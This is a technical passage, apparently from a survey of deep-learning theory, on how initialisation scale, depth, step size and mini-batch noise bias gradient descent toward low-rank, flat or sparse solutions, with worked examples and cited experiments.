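Depth produces sparsity only in some architectures. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) prove that in regression a fully connected linear network with one output approaches the least-l2 solution as its starting scale shrinks. On the two-weight example it would approach (1, 2), while the diagonal network approaches (0, 2.5). A diagonal network keeps the inputs apart, so each effective weight grows at its own rate, whereas a fully connected network mixes the inputs and gives individual coordinates no special role.

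Gradient descent on some linear convolutional networks tends to find weights made up of a few frequencies. In each of these cases, the architecture determines the sense in which the solution is simple.

### How singular values grow with depth

In a fully connected linear network with many outputs, small initial weights favour low-rank solutions, which are sparse in their singular values. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W. Any matrix is a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of components with non-zero singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and it relates to rank as the l1 norm relates to the number of non-zero weights.

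The standard test problem is matrix completion, where the known entries of a matrix are the training data and the missing entries are the test data. The completed matrix W is parameterised as a product of N full-sized matrices (a deep matrix factorisation), so the model does not limit its rank.

To see what depth does, suppose each layer contributes the same factor s to a singular value σ, so that σ = s^N. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises with σ. The factor in each layer changes at the rate −g·s^(N−1), because the other N − 1 factors multiply its effect. Adding up the effects of all N layers gives

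dσ/dt = −N·g·s^(2N−2) = −N·g·σ^(2−2/N)

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves this rule for every singular value of the product, provided the layers start out balanced in this sense. Small random starting weights are approximately balanced. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so the size of σ doesn't affect how fast it changes. With two layers, a singular value 100 times smaller than another changes 100 times more slowly under the same gradient. The factor is about 460 with three layers and 1,000 with four.

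### Learning components one at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a two-layer case that has an exact solution. The target is a symmetric matrix whose components have strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and all its entries are known. The model is W = U·Uᵀ, and every component starts at α. Each one follows

dσᵢ/dt = 2σᵢ·(μᵢ − σᵢ)

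Component i grows exponentially at first and levels off at μᵢ. For small α, it jumps from near zero to near μᵢ at about time log(1/α)/(2μᵢ), so components with larger μᵢ appear first.

With μ = (4, 1) and α = 10⁻⁶, the stronger component is halfway to its target at time 1.9 and the weaker one at time 6.9. At time 3 they are 3.999 and 0.0004, so W is almost exactly rank one. With α = 0.1 the stages overlap, and the weaker component has already reached 0.22 when the stronger one is halfway. The ordering also depends on the optimiser. Muon removes this ordering because it gives all directions of an update the same size.

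In this example training eventually learns both components, because the data determine the whole matrix. When entries are missing, training can stop as soon as a few components fit the known entries. Li and colleagues describe the process as greedy. Gradient flow from very small initial weights first searches for a rank-one matrix that fits. If it finds none, it adds the direction that reduces the loss fastest and continues with rank two, then rank three. They prove this for the rank-one stage under mild conditions and for the later stages under further technical assumptions. They also find that with three or more layers, the same behaviour occurs at much larger starting scales.

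Experiments by Arora and colleagues are consistent with this. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with factorisations of depth 2, 3 and 4. All three depths recovered the matrix when many entries were known, but depths 3 and 4 were much more accurate than depth 2 when few were. Making the starting scale even smaller changed the results at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depth 3 or 4.

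### Low rank or small norm

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) had proposed a simpler account, that gradient descent with small steps and a start close to zero finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The paper proved this in restricted settings, and Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any depth. But in their experiments with few known entries, the trained factorisations had a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank (a smooth version of rank that discounts weak components) than the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. When many entries are known, the two accounts predict the same matrix, so experiments in that setting can't distinguish between them.

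Li and colleagues then refuted the conjecture with a 4 × 4 matrix whose known entries are all 1 or 100. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits these entries has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow from a tiny initialisation instead reaches a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, go further with a 2 × 2 matrix. Its top-left entry is missing, its off-diagonal entries are both 1, and its bottom-right entry is 0. Call the missing entry a and suppose that the determinant of W is positive when training starts. A singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never gets there, so the determinant stays positive throughout training:

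a·W₂₂ − W₁₂·W₂₁ > 0

As training fits the known entries, W₁₂·W₂₁ approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0. The inequality can then hold only if a grows without limit, which makes every norm of W do the same. The matrix also gets closer to rank one. With a = 100, for example, its singular values are about 100 and 0.01. With common random starting weights, the initial determinant is positive with probability one half, and shrinking those weights doesn't change its sign.

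This shows that there is no norm for which matrix factorisation always finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data. The conclusion holds even if the norm stays finite. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, then by the same argument a must be at least 100 once the known entries fit, whereas the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at a = 0.01.

Norms remain the right description for other models, including diagonal networks. The theorem also covers only initialisations with a positive determinant, and it assumes that training drives the loss to zero. Razin and Cohen prove this assumption for one kind of two-layer initialisation and observe it in experiments at other depths. Even where the theorem applies, low rank is not a good guess for every dataset. If the missing entry were really 0, the error would grow without limit along with the prediction.

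### Neural collapse and softmax codes

In classification, the low-rank bias of depth can worsen generalisation. When training continues after a classifier has fitted the training set, its last layers often reach a regular arrangement called neural collapse, in which all examples of a class have the same features and the class averages point in directions as far apart as possible. For K classes, this arrangement has rank K − 1.

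Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, ask whether depth favours neural collapse. They replace the earlier part of the network with features that can take any value, followed by L linear layers, and train the model by gradient flow on cross-entropy without any penalty. The margin theorem for homogeneous networks applies to this model, so the long-run outcome depends on how large a margin the weights achieve for a given norm. Neural collapse is the global optimum with one linear layer, but only a local optimum with two layers and at least six classes, or three layers and at least four classes.

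The reason is that low-rank matrices shrink less when multiplied together. If a matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values, each is 1/√r, and the product of L + 1 such aligned matrices has norm r^(−L/2). For ten classes and L = 3, this norm is 1/27 under neural collapse, which has rank nine, and about 0.35 at rank two. The low-rank arrangement can therefore produce larger outputs from weights of the same size, even though its classes are separated by smaller angles.

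Garrod and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement within a restricted symmetric family has rank two and spaces the classes evenly around a circle. With ten classes, neighbouring classes are then only 36° apart, compared with about 96° under neural collapse. Arrangements of this type, called softmax codes, were already known from networks whose last hidden layer has too few units for neural collapse.

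Training dynamics near a small starting point also favour low-rank solutions over neural collapse. With L + 1 factors, each singular value has the growth exponent 2L/(L + 1), as in deep matrix factorisation with N = L + 1. When L is at least two, larger singular values grow proportionally faster than smaller ones and neural collapse becomes unstable. Garrod and colleagues prove this for specially structured starting weights. Width has the opposite effect, because in a very wide network with random starting weights the singular values begin to grow at nearly equal rates. This makes neural collapse more likely and may explain why practitioners see it so often.

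To test the predictions, Garrod and colleagues attached ReLU layers to a ResNet-20, a standard image network, and trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effective rank of the outputs fell as they added layers and generally rose with width, though depth had less effect on CIFAR-10. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with lower-rank outputs tended to generalise worse, with exceptions. Low rank helps in matrix completion because the matrices in those experiments are of low rank. The ten digit classes have no such structure, and representing them in fewer dimensions reduces the margins between them.

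### What carries over to non-linear networks

Razin and Cohen found one non-linear case that behaves like matrix factorisation. They trained tensor factorisations, which use arrays with more than two dimensions and correspond to a type of convolutional network that multiplies its units' outputs together. Gradient descent again tended towards solutions of low tensor rank. Vardi reports that later work extended the greedy low-rank theory to these models.

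Results for ReLU networks trained on the squared error are much weaker. According to Vardi, even for a single ReLU unit started at zero, there is no non-trivial function of the weights that gradient flow always minimises among the solutions that fit the data. The l2 norm is still a rough guide, because the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible. Exact results are possible for special data, such as training inputs that are all perpendicular to one another. In that case, a two-layer ReLU network reaches the fitting solution with the smallest l2 norm of its weights, under certain conditions on the initialisation.

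The low-rank bias doesn't always carry over to ReLU networks. Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow on the squared error does not minimise the rank of the weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets. The cited work also found some tendency towards low rank in deep ReLU networks, but only with weight decay or the logistic loss.

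## Step size: which solutions remain stable

Most of the results so far assume small steps. With larger steps, gradient descent can settle at some solutions that fit the data but not others, depending on how sharply the loss curves at each one.

### The stability limit

Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, it rises by ½λe² at distance e from the minimum, so its slope is λe. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

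e(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)·e(t)

If ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. Above 2, each step lands farther away on the opposite side. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness S, is no more than 2/η.

For the two-weight example, the loss here is half the squared error, ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)². The earlier calculations left out the ½, so their gradient and curvature were twice as large. The Hessian is the same everywhere, with eigenvalue 5 along (1, 2) and 0 along the line of solutions, so the limit on the step size is 0.4. From a start at zero, η = 0.3 takes the weights to (1.5, 3), then (0.75, 1.5), and eventually to (1, 2). With η = 0.5 they go to (2.5, 5), then (−1.25, −2.5), and diverge. As in any linear regression, the step size affects whether training converges but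 not which solution it converges to.

### Solutions with different sharpness

The step size can select among solutions only if they differ in sharpness, as they do in the two-layer diagonal network from the previous section, where wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². With a single training example, the sharpness at a solution is the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the uᵢ and vᵢ. For the input (1, 2), this is at least 4·|w1| + 16·|w2|.

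| Solution (w1, w2) | Lowest possible sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | 40 | 0.050 |
| (1, 2) | 36 | 0.056 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | 33.3 | 0.060 |
| (5, 0) | 20 | 0.100 |

A step size of 0.08 rules out the first three solutions and leaves only those with w2 between about −0.2 and 0.6. A small starting scale favours (0, 2.5), the sharpest of the four, so in this example step size and starting scale favour different solutions. The stability limit doesn't determine which of the remaining solutions training reaches, or explain how training gets from an unstable solution to a stable one.

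### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness during full-batch training. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the stability limit 2/η at 200. The sharpness rose to this limit, and the weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit.

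The researchers found the same pattern across many architectures and tasks. They called the initial rise progressive sharpening and the later regime the edge of stability. To check that the step size was limiting the sharpness, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

Avoiding the edge of stability would require very small steps. When a VGG image network was trained on CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so only a step size below about 0.0009 would have remained stable throughout. A smaller network trained with cross-entropy took 3,700 iterations with a stable step size and 1,000 with a larger one. Training with momentum still has a sharpness limit, but a different one. For the standard (Polyak) form with momentum parameter β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for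 β = 0.9.

Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, it usually falls again late in training, because the loss flattens as the margins grow. Researchers still lack an explanation for progressive sharpening.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches the question by adding up the changes in loss. If step k moves the weights by d(k), the loss changes by exactly

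−½·‖d(k)‖²·(2/η − r(k))

where r(k) is a weighted average of the curvature along that step. Summed over training, these changes equal the total change in loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, so if the squared step lengths add up to an ever larger total while the loss stays bounded, the average of r(k), weighted by those squared lengths, must approach 2/η. This holds from any starting point.

The condition on the step lengths is essential. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, the squared lengths add up to only 1.67, and the curvature along the steps stays at 5 instead of approaching 2/η = 20. Litman's theorem explains why curvature approaches 2/η if the weights keep moving, but not why a neural network's weights move that much.

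### How oscillation lowers sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) shows that the recovery at the edge comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Displacing the weights by x along the top eigenvector adds about ½x²S to the loss, where S is the sharpness. If S varies with the weights, this term adds ½x²∇S to the gradient. Each step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and this effect grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

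Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast descending the loss raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Then

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy)·x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η·(α − β·x(t)²/2)

While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα at each step. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and x grows, changing sign at every step. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the term with β outweighs α and the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness begins to rise again. In a quadratic loss, ∇S is zero, so nothing stops the oscillation, which is why the linear model diverges at η = 0.5.

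Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate the mechanism with the loss L(p, q) = e^(−p)·q². It describes a valley whose floor is the line q = 0 and which becomes wider as p increases. The curvature across the valley is 2e^(−p), and gradient descent gives

p(t+1) = p(t) + η·e^(−p(t))·q(t)²

q(t+1) = q(t)·(1 − 2η·e^(−p(t)))

The table follows a run with η = 1, for which the limit is 2.

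| Step | p | q | Curvature across the valley | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 2.44 | 0.012 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 0.049 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 2.06 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.47 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.46 | 0.0003 |

The loss first rises tenfold. Meanwhile, the oscillation pushes the weights along the valley until they reach a part wide enough to settle in. Gradient flow from the same start would reach the valley floor almost directly below, at p = −0.1975, where the curvature is still 2.44. Both end with zero loss, but at different solutions.

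Over longer periods, gradient descent at the edge behaves as if minimising the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove that it stays close to the path of this constrained problem when only one eigenvalue is at the limit and the loss keeps pushing the sharpness upwards. Their proof also needs other conditions on the loss, which they checked numerically on standard architectures.

### Central flows

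Often several eigenvalues reach the limit together, and the oscillations then interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid tracking each oscillation by averaging over them. The average displacement is zero, but the average squared displacement, σ², is not. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the averaged weights follow

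dθ/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, and σ² sets the strength of the penalty. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

σ² = 2α/β

This is the square of the threshold in the previous model. With this value, the penalty cancels the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness and leaves the rest unchanged. For several eigenvalues, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The researchers call the resulting path a central flow.

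The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. On a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them after training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations. The loss along a central flow always falls, which explains how training can make progress while the measured loss goes up and down. These results concern full-batch training, and extending them to mini-batches is an open problem.

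### The correction for small steps

Finite steps change the path of training even below the stability limit. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020), the explanation is that gradient descent follows gradient flow more closely on a modified loss:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)·‖∇L(θ)‖²

The penalty comes from the difference between one step of gradient descent and gradient flow over a time η. To second order, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian, because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent moves them by only −η∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², adding (η/4)·‖∇L‖² to the loss that gradient flow follows cancels the extra term and reduces the error per step from order η² to order η³.

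The penalty is zero at every solution because the gradient vanishes there, so it can affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path. Barrett and Dherin demonstrate this with a model whose output is a·b·x, trained on one example. Larger steps lead this model to solutions with a smaller norm, but the effect can be slight. For example, if the data require a·b = 1 and training starts at a = 3 and b = 0, a² + b² ends at 9.22 under gradient flow and at 8.99 with a step size of 0.15.

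All solutions with a·b = 1 also make the same predictions, so this example gives no evidence about generalisation. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies training at the edge of stability for losses that depend only on the product of two weights, including the cross-entropy for two classes. It proves that training which starts near a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η can converge to another minimum with sharpness just below 2/η. The weights at the two minima differ but compute the same function, so this result gives no evidence about generalisation either.

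Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the modified loss describes training only slightly better than gradient flow does when training is stable, and that it fails at the edge of stability. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises there, so the constraint on sharpness is a better candidate than the gradient penalty for explaining which solutions large steps lead to.

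### What stability implies for a function of one input

A limit on the sharpness of the loss can affect predictions only if it restricts the function that the network computes. Mulayoff and colleagues established such a restriction for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, according to a tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. These networks compute

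f(x) = Σ vₖ·ReLU(wₖ·x − bₖ) + c

The graph of f consists of straight pieces. Unit k creates a kink at tₖ = bₖ/wₖ, where the slope changes by |vₖ·wₖ|.

Suppose f fits the training data exactly, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The sharpness is then at least the squared length of the average gradient of f over the training inputs. The constant c contributes 1 to this squared length. For unit k, let P be the share of training inputs on which it is active, m their average distance from the kink, and a their average value. The output weight contributes (wₖ·P·m)², and the input weight and bₖ together contribute vₖ²·P²·(1 + a²). The sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers squared, so the unit contributes at least 2·|vₖ·wₖ|·g, where

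g = P²·m·√(1 + a²)

Since the sharpness is no more than 2/η, it follows that

Σ |vₖ·wₖ|·g(tₖ) ≤ 1/η − ½

So the larger the step size, the less total bending a stable solution can have, with each kink weighted by g. Like a limit on the l1 norm, this favours a few large kinks over many small ones. If the training loss is not zero, the bound has an extra term proportional to the square root of the loss.

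Wu, Wang and Fazel show the effect by fitting 30 noisy data points with a network of 1,000 hidden units and no explicit regularisation. The trained function had more linear pieces as they reduced the step size from 0.5 to 0.01. They also report a proof by Qiao and colleagues that any solution that passes through every noisy point must be so sharp that gradient descent can settle there only with extremely small steps. Large steps can therefore prevent a network from interpolating at all, as well as select among interpolating solutions.

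Qiao and colleagues prove that, in the interior of the data, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. If the training loss is also below the noise level, a network trained with a well-chosen step size can reach a mean squared error of order n^(−4/5). No kernel method can do better than n^(−3/4) on the same class of functions, so the network must learn features to reach the faster rate.

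The guarantee is much weaker near the ends of the data. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 for a kink at 0 but about 0.00017 for a kink at 0.9, where only 5% of the inputs lie further out. The same limit thus allows a kink about 800 times as large at 0.9 as at 0.

For classification with the logistic loss, low sharpness alone does not guarantee generalisation, as Wu, Wang and Fazel note. With this loss, a network can also reduce its sharpness by becoming more confident about examples it already classifies correctly.

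### High-dimensional and low-dimensional data

With d input numbers, each hidden unit bends the function along a hyperplane instead of at a point. The weak guarantee near the edge of the data then becomes a serious problem, because most high-dimensional data lie there. In a uniform ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains 65% of the volume when d = 10 and more than 99.99% when d = 100. A hyperplane can cut off a small cap containing few training examples, which makes P, and therefore g, tiny. Many units can each bend the function over a different cap while adding little sharpness. Liang and others named this neural shattering in 2025.

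Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that, with n examples in d dimensions, the worst gap between training and test error that the stability bound allows cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) when an input's direction is random and its distance from the centre is uniform between 0 and 1. Halving this lower bound requires about 45 times as many examples when d = 10, and more than 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 100.

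If all the inputs lie exactly on a sphere, the guarantee disappears. For any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere, with any labels between −D and D, a network with at most n hidden units can fit every label and have a sharpness of no more than

1 + (D² + 2)/n

A network can memorise its training data with units that are each active on just one example. With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, such a network remains stable for any step size up to 1.99. Low sharpness alone therefore cannot rule out memorisation, although the theorem does not show that gradient descent would find this network.

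Low-dimensional structure in the data restores the guarantee. Liang and colleagues prove that if the inputs lie in a union of m-dimensional balls inside the d-dimensional space, the gap for every network within the stability limit is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on m, not d, and experiments on synthetic data were consistent with this. The guaranteed rate is still slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples when m = 1 and about 16,000 times as many when m = 5. Real networks may improve faster, because this is an upper bound.

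In these results, the effect of step size depends on the shape of the data. They do not yet explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels at ordinary step sizes. If the guarantee applied to those networks, a fixed step size would stop them from fitting random labels once there were enough examples. But the theorem does not cover mini-batches or networks that deep, so the experiments do not contradict it.

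### Very large steps

For linear classifiers on separable data, instability is temporary. The loss flattens as the weights grow, so even a very large fixed step size η eventually becomes stable, after a number of steps roughly proportional to η. The weights still approach the direction with the largest margin. But Tarmoun and colleagues show that when the support vectors do not span the data, large steps can leave the weights pointing partly away from this direction at any finite time, and sometimes increase the deviation during the unstable phase. Since convergence to the largest margin is slow, the deviation could still be present when practical training stops.

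In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when neural networks are trained with the largest possible steps from the start. They define step sizes as large if they never fall below half the local stability limit and exceed the limit at least once every fixed number of steps. Their algorithm doubles or halves each step size to find roughly the largest one that keeps the loss below a reference value. The loss may rise for a time because the reference value can be higher than the current loss. They trained six architectures on 5,000-image subsets of four datasets, using full-batch gradient descent.

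The product of step size and sharpness was often above 2 from the first steps, so these runs skipped the usual period of gradual sharpening. Some reached the lowest possible sharpness. When the squared error is averaged over K classes, the curvature with respect to each output bias is always 2/K, so the sharpness cannot fall below 0.2 for ten classes or 0.02 for a hundred. The runs that reached this minimum early often stayed there for many iterations without reducing the training loss. They were near saddle points where the network had not learned useful features.

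With a step size of K, the sharpness limit for stability is 2/K. Galli and colleagues kept every step size below K so that training could also settle in slightly sharper regions. Runs that had stalled before this change reached a low training loss and better test accuracy.

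## Mini-batch noise: drift among solutions that fit

The previous sections mostly dealt with full-batch training. In SGD, mini-batches of B examples add a random error to each gradient. If this mini-batch noise persists once the loss is small, it can push the weights steadily from one solution to another, even though it averages to zero.

### Fast motion and slow drift

Fitting n examples imposes n equations on the weights. If a network has D weights and D is larger than n, the solutions typically form a connected surface with D − n dimensions. The weights can move along this surface without raising the loss, which increases only when they leave it.

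The cleanest case is label noise, in which a fresh random error of +δ or −δ is added to each target at every step. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, first worked out its effect. Take half the squared error as the loss, and let e be the displacement from a solution along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ. Then

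e(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)·e(t) + noise of variance η²δ²λ/B

After roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, the pull back towards the surface balances the noise, and the mean squared displacement settles at

V = ηδ²/(B·(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ηδ²/(2B)

For small steps, V is the same in every direction that leaves the surface. A displacement e adds ½λe² to the loss, so the average loss near a solution is higher by ½V times the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the trace of the Hessian, tr(H). If the trace varies along the surface, each step moves the weights by about

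−(η²δ²/4B)·∇tr(H)

with the gradient taken along the surface. Oscillation lowers sharpness in the same way at the edge of stability, but there instability causes the displacement, and here noise does.

The drift per step is proportional to η², so covering a fixed distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps. If the step size is reduced tenfold, the weights need ten times as many steps to settle near the surface and a hundred times as many to drift the same distance along it. In linear regression the Hessian is the same everywhere, so there is no drift.

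Blanc and colleagues proved that a solution attracts the weights only if no nearby solution has a smaller mean squared gradient of the network's output, a quantity proportional to tr(H) at a solution. Their proof followed the weights over only a short distance. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to longer distances and larger steps. With larger steps, the factor 2 − ηλ in V makes the noise push harder against large eigenvalues. The push against an eigenvalue at 90% of the stability limit 2/η is ten times as strong as against one near zero.

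Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived the exact limit of the drift over 1/η² steps as η shrinks to zero, for noise of any shape. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights also wander at random along the surface, and the steady part of the drift lowers the product of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues instead of their sum. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so no single quantity falls under every kind of noise. The quantity that falls also depends on the optimiser. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, show that with label noise Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

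### Where label noise leads

In the diagonal network with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the trace for the single input (1, 2) is

tr(H) = 4·(u₁² + v₁²) + 16·(u₂² + v₂²)

Suppose training has reached (1, 2) with both vᵢ at zero, and the target now switches at random between 4 and 6. With η = 0.001, the fluctuations in the weights reach a steady size within about a hundred steps. The drift equation then gives the following path.

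| Steps | Solution (w1, w2) | Trace of the Hessian | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 36 | 4 |
| 250,000 | (2.25, 1.37) | 31.0 | 5.88 |
| 500,000 | (3.89, 0.55) | 24.4 | 8.34 |
| 1,000,000 | (4.97, 0.02) | 20.1 | 9.95 |

The drift ends at (5, 0), whereas a small starting scale leads to (0, 2.5), which is also sparse. The trace weights each |wᵢ| by the square of its input, so label noise leads to the solution that uses the smaller input here. When all the inputs are +1 or −1, the weights are equal and the drift ends at the least-l1 solution.

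Li and colleagues use this to prove that label noise can improve generalisation. Training with label noise recovers a sparse rule from almost any starting weights, with about as few random examples as the least-l1 solution needs. In the kernel regime, gradient descent on n examples with d inputs has an expected error of at least 1 − n/d times the error of always predicting zero. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, it removes at most a tenth of that error. Label noise can therefore make up for a starting scale that is too large, provided the steps are small and training continues long enough.

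Blanc and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η². They also fitted 12 points with two-layer ReLU networks. Networks trained without label noise produced a different, irregular curve from each random start, while those trained with it joined the points by simple curves that hardly depended on the start.

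### Noise that vanishes at a solution

Ordinary mini-batch noise behaves differently once a network interpolates. With the squared error, the gradient for example i is

(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ)

The gradient from an example is zero when the network fits that example. If the network fits them all, every mini-batch gradient is zero and SGD stops, however sharp the solution is. Under cross-entropy the gradients never reach zero, but they shrink as the network becomes more confident.

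Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. No network can fit both copies, so the noise never vanishes. They suggest that other hard-to-fit data may have a similar effect, but their theorem does not cover this case. The networks Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fitted essentially every label, so persistent drift is a poor explanation of their accuracy.

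Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could improve a network that generalises poorly. They started a ResNet-18 from two sets of weights that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. One set came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from fitting random labels first and then the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then continued training while randomly changing 20% of the labels at each step. The network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from the first set and came within one percentage point of it from the second, so persistent noise can move a network to a much better solution. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose, but this correlation does not establish that the lower trace caused the improvement.

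The drift theorems mostly describe very small steps. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) call such steps "largely unrealistic in practice" in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. Their analysis allows fixed step sizes when the number of inputs is large. They train on fresh examples without label errors, and for suitable steps and starting weights the error falls exponentially to zero. The noise shrinks with the error, so even with fixed steps no noise remains to drive a long drift.

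### Replacing noise with an explicit penalty

Mini-batch noise can still affect the path before the network fits the data. For small steps and batches that together cover the training set, SGD on average follows gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4)·(average over batches of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²)

where L_B is the loss on one batch. The average equals ‖∇L‖², which full-batch training also penalises, plus the variance of the gradient between batches. Mini-batches therefore add a penalty on disagreement between parts of the training set. Since this is an ordinary function of the weights, it can be computed and added to the loss without any randomness.

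Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every update used all 50,000 training images, but they also divided the images into fixed blocks and penalised the squared gradient of each block. They trained for more steps and clipped the gradient, shortening it whenever its norm exceeded 0.25. The table gives accuracy on held-out images.

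| Training | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Clipping, penalty on blocks of 128, doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Clipping, penalty on blocks of 32, doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

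Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap and brought full-batch training to about the same training loss as SGD. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor optimisation rather than from losing a helpful bias. The penalty, together with the larger step size it made useful, added another 1.8 points. Adding the penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), which is consistent with mini-batches already supplying most of the penalty's effect.

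These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. With no altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after tuning. The method also matched or beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and came within about half a percentage point of it on a VGG network.

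So mini-batch noise is not necessary for good generalisation on this task. Not every kind of noise is sufficient, either. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient gave 61.41% or 79.25% accuracy, depending on the form of the noise, although those runs had only 300 updates. Mini-batch noise may still matter in ordinary SGD, because the penalty was designed to imitate its effect. Geiping and colleagues also kept weight decay and an architecture that earlier researchers had tuned for SGD, so other sources of bias remained.

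### When each example is seen about once

In all these experiments, the network saw the same images many times. If each example is used only once, every mini-batch is a fresh sample from the source, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. There is no fixed training set to memorise, so noise cannot cause drift among solutions that fit one. The loss still has many valleys, and noise could in principle affect whether training ends up in a better or worse one.

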